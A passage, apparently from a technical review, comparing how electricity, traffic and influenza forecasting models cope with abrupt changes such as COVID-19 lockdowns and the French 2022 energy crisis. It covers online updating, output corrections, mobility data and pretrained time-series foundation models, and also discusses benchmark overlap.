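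Prabowo and colleagues compared fixed and continually updated models on hourly electricity use in 13 building complexes in Melbourne. Their continual-learning method, FSNet, combines fast updates from the latest samples with slow updates that accumulate over a long history. All models trained on the first three months of data. Some then stayed fixed, while the rest updated every hour until the end of 2020. The table gives the MAE in kilowatt-hours for one complex, with only past electricity use and the calendar as inputs.

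| Method | Before lockdown | First lockdown | Between lockdowns | Second lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, fixed | 18.0 | 180.3 | 220.8 | 171.1 |
| LSTM, online learning | 11.4 | 21.4 | 22.5 | 17.6 |
| N-BEATS, fixed | 11.7 | 87.4 | 107.0 | 83.1 |
| N-BEATS, online learning | 7.9 | 15.7 | 18.1 | 16.5 |
| FSNet | 5.8 | 13.6 | 14.4 | 11.8 |
| Last hour's value | 53.7 | 50.6 | 60.7 | 40.1 |

N-BEATS is a neural network designed for time series. During the lockdowns, both fixed networks did worse than repeating the last hour's value, and the fixed LSTM's error exceeded the complex's average use of 160 kilowatt-hours. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of updating, because the fixed networks were trained on three months of data from early 2018, two years before the first lockdown, whereas EDF's model was trained on almost eight years of data and was about six months old when the lockdown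 began.

The comparison between updating methods is more useful. FSNet did best in 12 of the 13 complexes, beating the next-best method by an average of 35 percent. That average falls to about 29 percent without the two complexes where the next-best method was a fixed model. FSNet also has a different network design from its rivals, so some of its advantage may be unrelated to forgetting. In the remaining complex, a plain linear model that never updated was usually more accurate than FSNet.

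In nine of the 13 complexes, the best method for that complex had its largest error before the first lockdown. Prabowo and colleagues attribute this to steadier electricity use while people stayed at home. An abrupt change can thus make the target easier to predict once a model has adjusted. The pre-lockdown period also includes the months when the updating models had learned the least, which would raise its error even if the buildings had been equally predictable throughout.

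### Correcting traffic forecasts from outside

Another way to avoid forgetting is to keep the trained network fixed and correct its output. Machine-learning researchers call this test-time adaptation. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) distinguishes it from online forecasting, in which the forecaster keeps training.

Guo, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Online Test-Time Adaptation of Spatial-Temporal Traffic Flow Forecasting*, were the first to apply the technique to traffic flow. Their method, ADCSD, splits each forecast into a smooth trend and the remaining fluctuations. Two small networks correct these parts, and each sensor has its own weights for the corrections. The weights start at zero, so the output initially matches the original forecast. On two sets of California highway sensors, ADCSD reduced the MAE of three existing models by 1 to 10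 percent, with the smallest reduction for the most accurate model.

The researchers also tried TENT, a method from image recognition that updates a model without using outcomes, by making its predictions more confident. It raised one model's MAE from 20.7 to 54.5. Forecasters have little reason to take this risk, since they can observe the outcomes as time passes.

An even simpler correction is to add yesterday's error to today's forecast. Huang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Learning from Yesterday's Error*, work out when this helps. Suppose the model has a bias g, which changes by v from one day to the next, and the daily noise has variance σ². The expected squared errors are:

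- without the correction: g² + σ²
- with the correction: v² + 2σ²

Correcting today's forecast by yesterday's error adds yesterday's noise to today's, so the noise variance counts twice. If the bias is 10 and changes by 1 a day, and the noise variance is 25, the correction reduces the squared error from 125 to 51. If the bias is only 2, the correction raises the squared error from 29 to 51. In tests on bike trips in Chicago, the raw correction was worse than no correction.

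Huang and colleagues therefore smooth the correction. Their method, FORESEE, calculates tomorrow's correction as α times today's correction plus (1 − α) times today's error. A Kalman filter with constant Q converges to the same rule when it tracks a single drifting level. FORESEE runs four versions, with α between 0.7 and 1, and weights them by recent accuracy. The version with α = 1 never makes a correction, so the method can return to the original forecast when nothing has changed. FORESEE also averages errors across neighbouring districts and hours, where forecasts tend to be wrong in the same direction.

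The researchers trained models on trips from January to November 2019 and used them to forecast the next hour's demand from January to June 2020. The table gives the MAE with one of these models, STGCN. DSOF updates a small second network on both stored past samples and the newest ones.

| Data | No updating | Plain online learning | DSOF | FORESEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York taxis | 6.71 | 4.86 | 5.12 | 3.91 |
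| New York bikes | 5.14 | 4.94 | 4.45 | 4.43 |
| Chicago taxis | 1.39 | 1.25 | 3.52 | 1.19 |
| Chicago bikes | 1.34 | 1.40 | 1.72 | 1.30 |

FORESEE improved on the original forecast in all seven datasets and with all three models tested, though by only 2 to 3 percent for bikes in Boston and Chicago with STGCN. Gradient updates reduced the error for New York taxis but increased it elsewhere. With DSOF, the error for Chicago taxis was two and a half times that of the unchanged model. Huang and colleagues attribute the increases to overfitting where behaviour had changed little. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) cites other studies in which continual adaptation was less accurate than no adaptation, and did worse when successive observations were correlated, as they are in nearly every time series.

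### When outcomes arrive late

Researchers testing an updating method can easily overlook the wait for outcomes. *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2024) gives the example of a forecast made at step 5 for steps 6, 7 and 8. The full outcome is known only at step 8, so a model that updates on it at step 6 uses information from the future. Models in some earlier experiments were updated this way, and the reported gains would not be available in practice.

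ADCSD's tests seem to have the same flaw. Guo and colleagues forecast the next hour in 12 five-minute steps, and their procedure supplies all 12 outcomes one step after the forecast, when only one would really be available. The true gains may therefore be smaller than the reported 1 to 10 percent. The electricity competition avoided this problem because the organisers released the data day by day.

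*Unmix Drift* (2026) describes several methods researchers have developed to use the waiting time. Act-Now updates the model on the part of the outcome that has already arrived and fills in the rest with the model's own estimates. PROCEED, the method in the 2024 paper, compares the current inputs with those of the last forecast whose outcome is complete, and adjusts the model's parameters according to the difference. This can work when a change shows up in the inputs, but not when the same inputs have begun to lead to different outcomes, because there is then no difference to measure.

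The delay before a forecast can be checked is a minor problem for traffic forecasts an hour ahead but a serious obstacle for the Veterans Health Administration's model, which predicts 90 days ahead. Even with prompt data, a filter cannot correct for a break until the first forecast after it has gone wrong.

### Growing sensor networks

Over longer periods, the set of places to forecast changes as well as their behaviour. *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic* (Yin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) assembles up to 27 years of highway records from nine Californian districts whose sensor networks grew, in one case from 6 sensors to 572. Each year's task uses 31 days of data, with the first 60 percent for training and the last 20 percent for testing. The table gives the MAE, in vehicles per five minutes, for all sensors and for those that were absent the year before.

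| Method | District 4, all | District 4, new | District 5, all | District 5, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once, in the first year | 42.1 | 41.5 | 27.4 | 24.9 |
| Last value | 27.7 | 23.5 | 15.3 | 13.2 |
| Retrained from scratch every year | 22.1 | 18.7 | 11.9 | 10.4 |
| Same, with corrections during the test | 22.0 | 18.6 | 11.9 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuned every year on all sensors | 21.4 | 18.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 |
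| Fine-tuned every year on new sensors only | 23.7 | 17.8 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| PECPM | 20.8 | 17.3 | 13.5 | 10.0 |

The model that trained only once did worse than repeating the last value. It started with little data, because District 5 had only six sensors in its first year and most of District 4's first-year readings were missing. Updating the model every year removed most of the error. Fine-tuning the previous year's model was also better than training a new one in every district and every repetition, which suggests that some of what a model learns about traffic stays useful for more than a year.

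Correcting forecasts during the test improved accuracy very little. The correction method, ST-TTC, waits the full hour until an outcome is complete, so its small gains are achievable in practice. The test covers about six ordinary days and begins six days after the training data end, so the model had little time to become outdated and ST-TTC had little to correct.

Updating a model can make it forget what it learned earlier. Fine-tuning only on new sensors produced some of the best forecasts for those sensors, but across all sensors it did worse than training from scratch. Part of this gap arose because the model was not updated in years without new sensors. PECPM, a continual-learning method, is designed to reduce forgetting by storing typical traffic patterns and training again on old examples. It had the lowest error of all 13 methods in District 4, but in District 5 its error across all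 sensors was higher than that of yearly retraining.

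## The case for adding data on people's movements

Chen and colleagues try to remove the cause of forecast errors, whereas daily updating corrects errors after they appear. They think forecasts went wrong in 2020 because the models had no measure of how people were behaving, and that the remedy is to add one to the inputs.

Suppose a city's electricity demand is 50 megawatts plus half a megawatt for each point on a travel index. On a normal day the index is 100 and demand is 100 megawatts. In lockdown the index falls to 40 and demand to 70 megawatts. A model with only weather and calendar inputs forecasts 100 megawatts on both days. A model that also uses the index, and has learned that each point adds half a megawatt, forecasts both days correctly without being updated. But if the index stayed near 100 throughout the training data, the model could not have learned this relationship.

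### Twelve regions in May 2020

Chen and colleagues used two public indices of mobility. Google reported visits to places such as shops, transit stations and workplaces, plus a measure for residential areas, all relative to the median for five weeks in January and early February 2020. Apple counted requests for driving, walking and transit directions, relative to 13 January 2020. Because both series began in 2020, a single region offered only a few months of data, most of them with unusually little travel. The researchers tried to compensate by combining data from regions that locked down and reopened at different speeds.

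They studied Britain, Germany, France, California, New York State, three parts of Texas, and the areas of Seattle, Chicago, Boston and the Mid-Atlantic. Four models forecast hourly demand a day ahead for the first half of May 2020:

- The old model was a neural network trained on 2018 and 2019, without mobility data.
- The retrained model had the same design but learned only from 15 February to 30 April 2020.
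- The mobility model learned from the same weeks, with the indices as extra inputs.
- The multi-task model added data from similar regions.

The multi-task network had five layers. Regions in a group shared the first three, and each region had its own last two. Seattle's group, for example, also contained Chicago, Boston and the Mid-Atlantic. Training took small batches of data from each region in turn and adjusted the shared layers along with that region's own. The researchers then froze the shared layers and fine-tuned the rest on one region at a time. Since nobody published mobility forecasts, the inputs for predicting the next day combined that day's weather forecast with the current day's mobility data.

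The table gives the MAPE for six of the regions and the average for all twelve.

| Region | Old model | Retrained | Mobility | Mobility and multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 15.0 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| Chicago | 14.4 | 17.9 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Boston | 6.6 | 15.3 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Texas coast | 7.4 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Germany | 7.7 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| France | 22.7 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Mean of 12 regions | 11.4 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 3.1 |

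Retraining on recent data barely changed the average error and made forecasts worse in seven of the twelve regions. In Boston the error more than doubled. The retraining data covered only eleven weeks, a short record for a network of this size, and mixed ordinary weeks with lockdown weeks.

The retrained model and the single-region mobility model both did much better in the first test week than in the second. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the networks had learned details of a few weeks that soon stopped applying. The multi-task model remained accurate in both weeks, probably because its shared layers had to fit several regions at once and so were less likely to learn patterns peculiar to one region. But a two-week test is too short to show how long that accuracy would have lasted.

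### Separating mobility from the rest of the design

The retrained and mobility models learned from the same weeks, so the drop in error from 11.3 to 5.4 percent is good evidence that the indices helped this network. The further drop to 3.1 percent came from multi-task learning. The experiment did not include a multi-task model without mobility data, so we can't tell from it how much mobility data would have improved such a model. That model would also have had several times as much training data as the retrained one, and it might have avoided much of the overfitting that made the retrained model's forecasts so poor.

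Chen and colleagues report that their final model was on average 3.98 times better than the old one. This is the mean of twelve ratios, and the ratios above 6 for Seattle and Chicago raise it. Dividing the old model's average error by the final model's gives 3.6.

The old model is also a weak baseline. Its error in France was 22.7 percent, while EDF's additive model, with no updates or mobility data, had an error of 3.1 percent from mid-April to early June. Even the multi-task model had a higher error than EDF's, at 4.1 percent. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the EDF researchers used observed temperatures and a longer period. Still, the size of the difference suggests that a better model would have had much less error for mobility data to remove.

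A mobility input also makes it possible to estimate demand under conditions that haven't happened yet. Chen and colleagues projected Seattle's demand for July 2020 and January 2021, once with mobility at 90 percent of normal and once with mobility still at its spring level. The projected January peak was more than 300 megawatts lower in the low-mobility scenario. A model that is only adjusted using its past errors can't be used to compare scenarios this way. But the network's training data on mobility covered only late winter and spring, so both projections were for seasons outside that data.

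### Mobility, prices and case counts

Ruan and colleagues tested a simpler use of mobility data, which leaves the existing model alone and adjusts its output:

corrected forecast = original forecast + a + b · M

M is the previous day's mobility, from the location-data company SafeGraph. The researchers estimated the correction from a small number of the model's errors during the pandemic. They also tried the electricity price and the number of confirmed COVID-19 cases in place of mobility. The table gives the MAPE for New York City from 21 March to 30 June 2020, with the error from earlier in the year for comparison.

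| Model | Before 21 March | Unchanged | Fine-tuned on new data | With price | With cases | With mobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 3.10 | 8.63 | 8.73 | 6.22 | 7.34 | 5.25 |
| Random forest | 2.84 | 8.20 | 8.20 | 6.58 | 8.93 | 6.15 |
| Support vector machine | 4.54 | 10.79 | 10.69 | 7.27 | 6.88 | 6.84 |

Adding mobility data produced the lowest error with all three models, though with the support vector machine it beat adding case counts by only 0.04 points. Adding case counts had inconsistent effects and made the random forest less accurate. Fine-tuning barely helped, perhaps because two weeks of new observations had little influence compared with the older data. The French Kalman filter had the same problem when it weighted every day equally.

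The price correction achieved between 71 and 89 percent of the improvement from the mobility correction, which is surprising because prices are only indirectly linked to people's habits. The constant a may explain part of this. If a model forecasts too much demand nearly every day, a constant removes the average excess regardless of M. Prices also tend to fall when demand does, so they carry some information about recent demand. The researchers did not include a correction with the constant alone, which would have shown how much mobility itself contributed.

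A study of New York State was less favourable to mobility. Wang and Wang (2021), in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, forecast the ten weeks after the stay-at-home order of 22 March 2020 with three kinds of neural network:

| MAPE, percent | Fully connected | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all earlier days | 4.48 | 5.32 | 4.85 |
| Trained on earlier weekends only | 4.04 | 3.85 | 4.13 |
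| Weekends and completed lockdown weeks, with weather | 4.08 | 4.26 | 4.04 |
| Same, with mobility in place of weather | 4.84 | 5.21 | 5.26 |
| Same, with case counts in place of weather | 7.15 | 5.38 | 8.05 |

The best remedy for two of the three networks was to train them only on weekend data, which required no new data. This worked because people had spent more of their weekends at home. A similar approach failed in France, where treating every day as a Saturday made the forecasts too low.

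Wang and Wang conclude that mobility helped slightly, but they compare all three networks with the LSTM's original error of 5.32 percent. The other two networks did worse with mobility than they had originally. The test was also harsh, because the researchers replaced the weather inputs with mobility and never combined the two. The results are decent evidence against case counts, which did worse than mobility in every network, but the test didn't measure what mobility adds to a model that already has the temperature.

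### Street counts in Melbourne

Prabowo and colleagues added data from 42 pedestrian counters to their electricity forecasts for Melbourne buildings to test whether it would help a model that never updates. For the building complex in the earlier table, the fixed LSTM's MAE during the first lockdown rose from 180 to 185 kilowatt-hours when the counts were added. The model was trained on data from when the streets were as busy as usual, so it had no examples of electricity use when they were almost empty.

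FSNet, which updated every hour, had an error of 13.6 without pedestrian counts and 11.8 with them. Adding both the counts and the temperature raised the error to 14.5, and the researchers suspect that the extra inputs led to overfitting. In five of the 13 complexes, the most accurate version used pedestrian counts, which usually reduced the error there by 3 to 23 percent. Citywide counts may not predict a particular building's electricity use well, especially if its residents use more when they stay in.

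### The French energy crisis of 2022

Two years later, French electricity demand departed from its usual pattern again. After gas supplies fell and many nuclear plants went offline, the government asked people to save energy. Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023), in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, estimate that demand from 10 October 2022 to 1 March 2023 was 10.6 percent lower than expected from the temperature and the calendar.

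The researchers, from EDF, the Sorbonne and the phone company Orange, built an index of work from Orange's network data. It counts people who visited an area during the day more than five times in 15 days but did not spend the previous or current night there. The areas are the 101 second-level administrative divisions of mainland France, so the index includes people who commute between divisions but not those who live and work in the same one.

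Doumèche and colleagues kept EDF's models and trained others to predict those models' remaining errors from the phone data. The table gives the MAPE for the crisis period. The two right-hand columns exclude holidays and adjacent days.

| Model | Without phone data | With phone data | Without, no holidays | With, no holidays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model, never updated | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.60 | 2.43 |
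| Kalman filter, Q = 0 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.20 | 1.63 |
| Kalman filter, constant Q | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.58 | 1.39 |
| VIKING | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| Weighted combination | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.36 | 1.28 |

Updating reduced the additive model's error by 1.6 points, while the phone data alone reduced it by 0.2. Using both lowered the best forecast's error from 1.8 to 1.6 percent. Obst and colleagues had already planned in 2020 to add mobility data to their adaptive models, because its effect would probably vary over time.

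Part of the gain came from holidays. With holidays excluded, the best forecast's error fell only from 1.33 to 1.28 percent, which is within the margin of uncertainty, and VIKING became slightly worse. Doumèche and colleagues cite an estimate that each percentage point of error costs a supplier up to roughly $100,000 a year per gigawatt of peak demand. By that estimate, a gain of 0.2 points would be worth up to about $1.6 million a year on a grid with a peak of 80 gigawatts.

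The phone data might improve forecasts more with a longer record, since they covered only July to February in four successive years. However, the equations use the index for the day being forecast, which no operator would have in time. Chen and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues used the previous day's index instead. Orange would also need a few days to clean and adjust the data, and the researchers leave the effect of this delay to later work. The gain of about 10 percent is therefore closer to what a forecaster would get from knowing tomorrow's commuting in advance.

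The best support for the missing-input argument comes from simpler additive models in the same study. With temperature, recent demand and the calendar as inputs, the error was 1.5 percent in the preceding summer and 4.3 percent in the crisis. Replacing the calendar with the work index raised the summer error to 1.9 percent but lowered the crisis error to 3.1 percent. Using both brought the crisis error back to 4.3 percent. When habits have changed, a measure of what people are doing is a better input than the calendar, which reflects what they usually do on a given day.

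However, a model with only temperature and the work index had an error of 8.1 percent in the crisis. Most of the fall in demand probably came from people using less electricity in the same places, for example by heating less, which can't be measured from phone locations. In a lockdown, by contrast, travel and electricity demand fall for the same reason. Mobility data are therefore more useful when a disruption changes where people are than when it only changes their behavior in the same places.

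*Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* (Antoniadis, Gaucher and Goude, 2021) used a different indicator for the French lockdown, a University of Oxford index of government restrictions. Forecasters can learn of a restriction when a government announces it, before anyone's movements change. But such an index doesn't measure whether people follow the rules, and it would have been of little use in 2022, when the savings were voluntary.

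### What became of the public indices

The free indices that made the twelve-region experiment possible are no longer updated. Apple (2020) released its index on 14 April 2020, about a month after the lockdowns began in France and Boston, so no grid operator could have used it in the first weeks. The series ends on 13 April 2022, according to Rearc's listing of the dataset, *COVID-19 Apple Mobility Trends Reports*. Google last updated its *Community Mobility Reports* (2022) on 15 October 2022, five days after the fall in French demand that Doumèche and colleagues identify as the start of the energy-saving period.

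Even while the indices were still being published, they could change for reasons unrelated to behaviour. Google warns in its documentation that a revised calculation may have shifted several of its categories up or down, starting between 11 and 18 April 2020. Those dates fall within Chen and colleagues' training period, so a network could be trained on such a shift as if it were a change in how much people travel.

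Private data can replace the public indices, but only for those with access to it. Doumèche and colleagues published their code and electricity data, but the mobility indices from Orange are still not public, so outsiders can reproduce only the forecasts that don't use Orange's indices.

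## The case for pretraining on very large collections of series

Developers train a time-series foundation model once, on series from energy, transport, sales, weather and many other fields, and anyone can then apply it to a new series without a mobility index or a local training set. Supporters expect that if the collection is varied enough, the model will be able to forecast demand in a new city or after a lockdown because it has seen similar patterns elsewhere. Unlike the pooled river models, foundation models can't rely on a shared mechanism, only on shapes that unrelated series have in common, such as daily cycles, trends and sudden drops.

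### How the model continues a series

The best-known families are Chronos from Amazon, TimesFM from Google and Moirai from Salesforce. All use a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, describe TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026 and which has 330 million parameters. It makes a forecast in four steps:

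1. It rescales the recent values of the series by their own level and spread.
2. It cuts the rescaled series into patches of 32 consecutive values and converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the transformer can process.
3. The transformer combines the tokens, giving more weight to the earlier patches that matter most for the forecast.
4. For each future step it produces nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and reverses the rescaling. The median is the point forecast.

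The first version of Chronos treats each value as a token. According to *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026), it adapts the T5 language model, generates possible continuations token by token, and converts them back into values.

In training, the model repeatedly forecasts the next part of a series from the part before it. *t0* (2026), which introduces a smaller model of the same kind, uses a penalty that Chronos-2 also uses. For a quantile q, an outcome y and a forecast ŷ, the penalty is

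q · (y − ŷ) if y is above ŷ, and (1 − q) · (ŷ − y) if it is below.

When a model is trained to forecast the 90th percentile, an outcome 10 units above the forecast adds 9 to the loss and an outcome 10 units below adds 1. Training therefore raises the forecast until about nine outcomes in ten fall below it.

TimesFM-3's training data contains more than a trillion time points from public datasets, Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and artificial series. After training, the model's only information about a new place is the window of recent values.

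### A break inside the window

Suppose the government orders people to stay at home, and a city's electricity demand falls from 100 to 70 megawatts and stays there. Ten days later, the model's three-week input window contains both levels. A model that has learned from many series with similar drops can then forecast from 70 without being updated. On the first morning, however, the window contains only the old level and no sign of the order.

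Ebrahim and El-Kotory tested the easier case with artificial series. The level jumped by ten times the standard deviation of the noise, 70 percent of the way through the history. The shortest histories had 24 points, so at least seven came after the jump. TimesFM-3 was slightly more accurate than classical methods such as ARIMA. Its 80 percent intervals were about half as wide but still contained 83 to 89 percent of outcomes. The classical intervals were too wide because the jump had inflated their estimates of the noise. TimesFM-3 may have had an advantage because the artificial series in such training collections can include level shifts.

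Old values in the window can still make forecasts less accurate. In a dataset of COVID-19 deaths, the *t0* model's error was 22 percent lower when it used only the last 64 points than when it used the full history of 182. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) improved a pretrained model's forecasts of infectious disease without retraining, by giving it information about when the change had occurred. This method, like the one-off reset of the French Kalman filter, needs someone to supply the date.

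Forecasts can also go wrong when a temporary shock ends. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) found that forecasts overshot just after a shock subsided. After the pandemic they remained biased, and their intervals were too wide.

Critics think average error hides failures that follow a break in the data. *Universal Time Series Foundation Models Rest on a Category Error* (2026) proposes measuring "time-to-recovery", the number of data points after a break before a model's error returns to its earlier level. This could matter because, in a traffic study cited in *Severe but Harmless*, the overall error was 3 miles per hour, but errors were about 11 miles per hour when traffic changed from one state to another.

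Some newer models also accept covariates, which could supply the missing cause. For German electricity prices, adding the grid operator's forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output reduced the *t0* model's loss by 51 percent. But adding covariates known in advance made results worse on 11 of 30 tasks. A mobility index could be added in the same way, but if it had barely moved before the break, it would have the same drawback as in a locally trained model.

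### Influenza in later seasons and unseen regions

In a June 2026 study, Jafari and colleagues compared general pretraining with training on the task itself. Their main data are about twenty years of weekly records from ten US health regions, showing the share of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness (fever with a cough or sore throat and no other known cause). They tested 17 deep-learning models on forecasts one to four weeks ahead. In one test, the models forecast later periods in the regions they had trained on. The table gives the MSE on rescaled data for some of the models.

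| Model | Training data | 1 week | 4 weeks | Average, weeks 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | Influenza | 0.145 | 1.981 | 0.962 |
| TimeLLM | Language model, fine-tuned on influenza | 0.394 | 1.050 | 0.724 |
| Chronos-T5-base | General collection only | 0.151 | 1.247 | 0.683 |
| LSTM | Influenza | 0.145 | 0.735 | 0.449 |
| PatchTST | Influenza | 0.129 | 0.722 | 0.439 |
| PatchTST | Road traffic, then influenza | 0.131 | 0.684 | 0.422 |
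| PatchTST | COVID-19 deaths, then influenza | 0.133 | 0.686 | 0.419 |
| PatchTST | M4, then influenza | 0.130 | 0.677 | 0.415 |
| PatchTST | Flu hospital admissions, then influenza | 0.124 | 0.678 | 0.412 |
| MultiFoundationCore | Several pretrained models, combined | 0.118 | 0.627 | 0.382 |

General pretraining did not make up for a lack of influenza data. Zero-shot Chronos had an average error 56 percent higher than PatchTST trained only on influenza data, and its one-week-ahead forecasts were slightly worse than ARIMA's. The study tested earlier versions of Chronos, not Chronos-2. The researchers' own model, MultiFoundationCore, had the lowest error.

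Pretraining helped more when fine-tuning followed. Together they reduced PatchTST's average error by 4 to 6 percent, with most of the gain in forecasts three and four weeks ahead. Retraining PatchTST from scratch every ten weeks, with no pretraining, reduced the error by a similar amount, from 0.439 to 0.422.

The result for hospital admissions may slightly overstate the benefit of pretraining. Those records cover only about the last three flu seasons, and the test period seems to be the last two to four years, so the pretraining and test data probably overlap unless the researchers shortened the pretraining data. Pretraining on M4, a collection of about 100,000 mostly economic and business series from a 2018 forecasting competition, does not have this problem and helped almost as much.

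In the other test, Jafari and colleagues withheld whole regions from training. The table compares separate one-week forecasts in the two tests.

| Model | Later periods, known regions | Unseen regions | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.127 | 0.166 | 31% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.143 | 0.191 | 34% |
| LSTM | 0.122 | 0.197 | 61% |
| iTransformer | 0.132 | 0.256 | 94% |
| Chronos-T5-base, zero-shot | 0.151 | 0.218 | 44% |
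| Chronos-Bolt-base, zero-shot | 0.193 | 0.247 | 28% |

The two Chronos models help separate the transfer gap from a change in difficulty. Neither was trained on any of the ten regions, so withholding a region from the training set should not have raised their errors. Their errors still rose by 28 and 44 percent, which suggests that the second test set was harder. PatchTST's error rose by 31 percent, which is within that range and gives little sign of a transfer gap, while iTransformer's error rose much more. However, the withheld regions probably had the same flu seasons as the training regions, which could have helped the trained models.

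Over four weeks, PatchTST's average error was 0.449 in unseen regions and 0.439 in known ones, compared with 0.502 and 0.454 for the Temporal Fusion Transformer and 0.609 and 0.449 for the LSTM. The four-week test included no pretrained model, so the benefit of pretraining at longer horizons remains untested for new regions. One week ahead, PatchTST had a clearly lower error in unseen regions than any version of Chronos, so influenza data from other regions were more useful than a very large collection of unrelated series.

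Jafari and colleagues also tested transfer between the two flu measures, using the last six months of the illness records. Pretraining on hospital admissions reduced PatchTST's average error from 0.363 to 0.315 and the Temporal Fusion Transformer's from 0.428 to 0.346. With only three years of illness records, the Temporal Fusion Transformer's error was 0.583. Adding admissions as a covariate reduced it to 0.486, a smaller improvement than that from having twenty years of illness records.

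Illness records also improved forecasts of hospital admissions. When trained on three years of admissions, a very small specialised LSTM had an average error of 0.00262, compared with 0.00361 for PatchTST. These errors are on a different scale from those for illness. Adding illness records reduced the LSTM's error to 0.00237, almost as low as the 0.00224 reached by MultiFoundationCore, a combination of pretrained models that also used illness records.

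### Electricity, traffic and short histories

Foundation models have a clearer advantage on the main public benchmarks. The usual reference there is seasonal naive, a version of the last-value baseline that repeats the value from the same point in the previous day, week or year. *t0* reports that, across the 97 tasks of the GIFT-Eval benchmark, error was lower than this reference by 33 percent for TimesFM-3, 30 percent for Chronos-2 and 27 percent for Moirai-2.

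The size of such gains depends on the baseline forecast used for comparison. In *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models*, ChandraMohan (2026) forecast eight hourly electricity series from Morocco, Portugal, Australia and France. He compared two Chronos models first with a forecast that repeats the value from the same hour a week earlier, then with whichever of four simple rules had done best in the preceding weeks. The table gives the median reduction in MAE.

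| Model and horizon | Against last week's value | Against the chosen rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt, one day | 36.1% | 18.4% |
| Chronos-2, one day | 39.0% | 23.4% |
| Chronos-Bolt, one week | 17.3% | 11.9% |
| Chronos-2, one week | 18.7% | 15.3% |

Simeone (2026) tested four foundation models on Texas demand from 2020 to 2024 and compared them throughout with a forecast that repeats last week's value. Part of any advantage the models showed may come from that choice of reference.

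ChandraMohan's locally trained models were more accurate than the Chronos models in only 4 of 30 cases at each horizon. But they were weak baselines, since they were usually less accurate than the simple rules too. In *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026), Chronos-2 outperformed a wider set of locally trained neural networks, both zero-shot and after fine-tuning. Meyer, Zapata Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) found in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Short-Term Household Electricity Load Forecasting* that earlier foundation models performed about as well for individual households as transformers trained from scratch.

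*Severe but Harmless* cites a benchmark of ten transport datasets in which zero-shot Chronos-2 was the best model or close to it, and a study in which zero-shot models failed to forecast demand for cloud computing. Such differences may depend on how similar the training collection is to the target, since *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) found that this similarity strongly affects zero-shot accuracy.

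Pretraining helps especially when a place has a short record. Ebrahim and El-Kotory forecast 1,000 monthly series from M4 with different amounts of history. They measured accuracy by the mean absolute scaled error, which divides the forecast's MAE by the error, in the past data, of repeating the value from the same month a year earlier. With only 24 months of history, TimesFM-3 scored 1.046 and the best classical method, a combination of three models, scored 1.096. With the full history, a median of 281 months, both scored 0.929.

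A pretrained model still needs some recent values. The *t0* model's error on hourly series was 42 percent higher with 64 hours of history than with its full window. A new traffic sensor would take weeks to provide enough readings for the model's best forecasts.

### Models pretrained on many cities

Urban foundation models are pretrained only on city data and add information about how locations connect. *TopoST* (2026) writes the zero-shot forecast for a new city as Ŷ = F(X, A), where X contains the city's recent readings, A records which locations are linked, and F is the pretrained model. The new city can differ from the source cities in its number of sensors, its road network and even the quantity measured, and its sensors do not have to be matched with theirs.

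*Damba-ST* (2025) describes two such models. OpenCity, a traffic forecaster, uses transformers for changes over time and a graph network for links between roads. Its developers pretrained it on large traffic datasets from multiple cities so that it could forecast unseen regions without fine-tuning. UniST handles both sensor networks and grid maps. After pretraining, a second stage fine-tunes the model for a new city or task using stored spatial and temporal patterns.

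This approach is closer to pooled training on rivers than to Chronos, because the training places are all cities. *Damba-ST* calls OpenCity's zero-shot performance impressive, and *UrbanFM* (2026) credits joint training on several cities with better transfer between them. But a model that has only recent traffic and a road graph lacks the descriptors that river models use, so it must infer local habits from a short window that may not include a school holiday.

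### When the test data are not new

A forecast can count as zero-shot under the usual definition, such as the one in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), even if the model's pretraining collection included the test series.

This is a common risk, because developers and benchmark designers use the same public archives. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the use of 401 datasets across 22 models in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*. Only 6 percent of the datasets had never been in any model's training data. Some developers used a dataset of Australian electricity demand for pretraining, while others used it as a zero-shot test. Part of that dataset circulates under another name with every value divided by 1,000, so a search for matching names or values would miss the copy.

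Overlap can also be indirect. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on the German stock index through the crash of early 2020 and then forecasts the American index for the same weeks. The model never trained on the American index, but it learned the shape of the crash from the German one. A test on electricity demand in March 2020 has the same weakness if the training collection contains other series that fell that month. What the model learned might be useful in a future lockdown, but such a test cannot show whether it would be.

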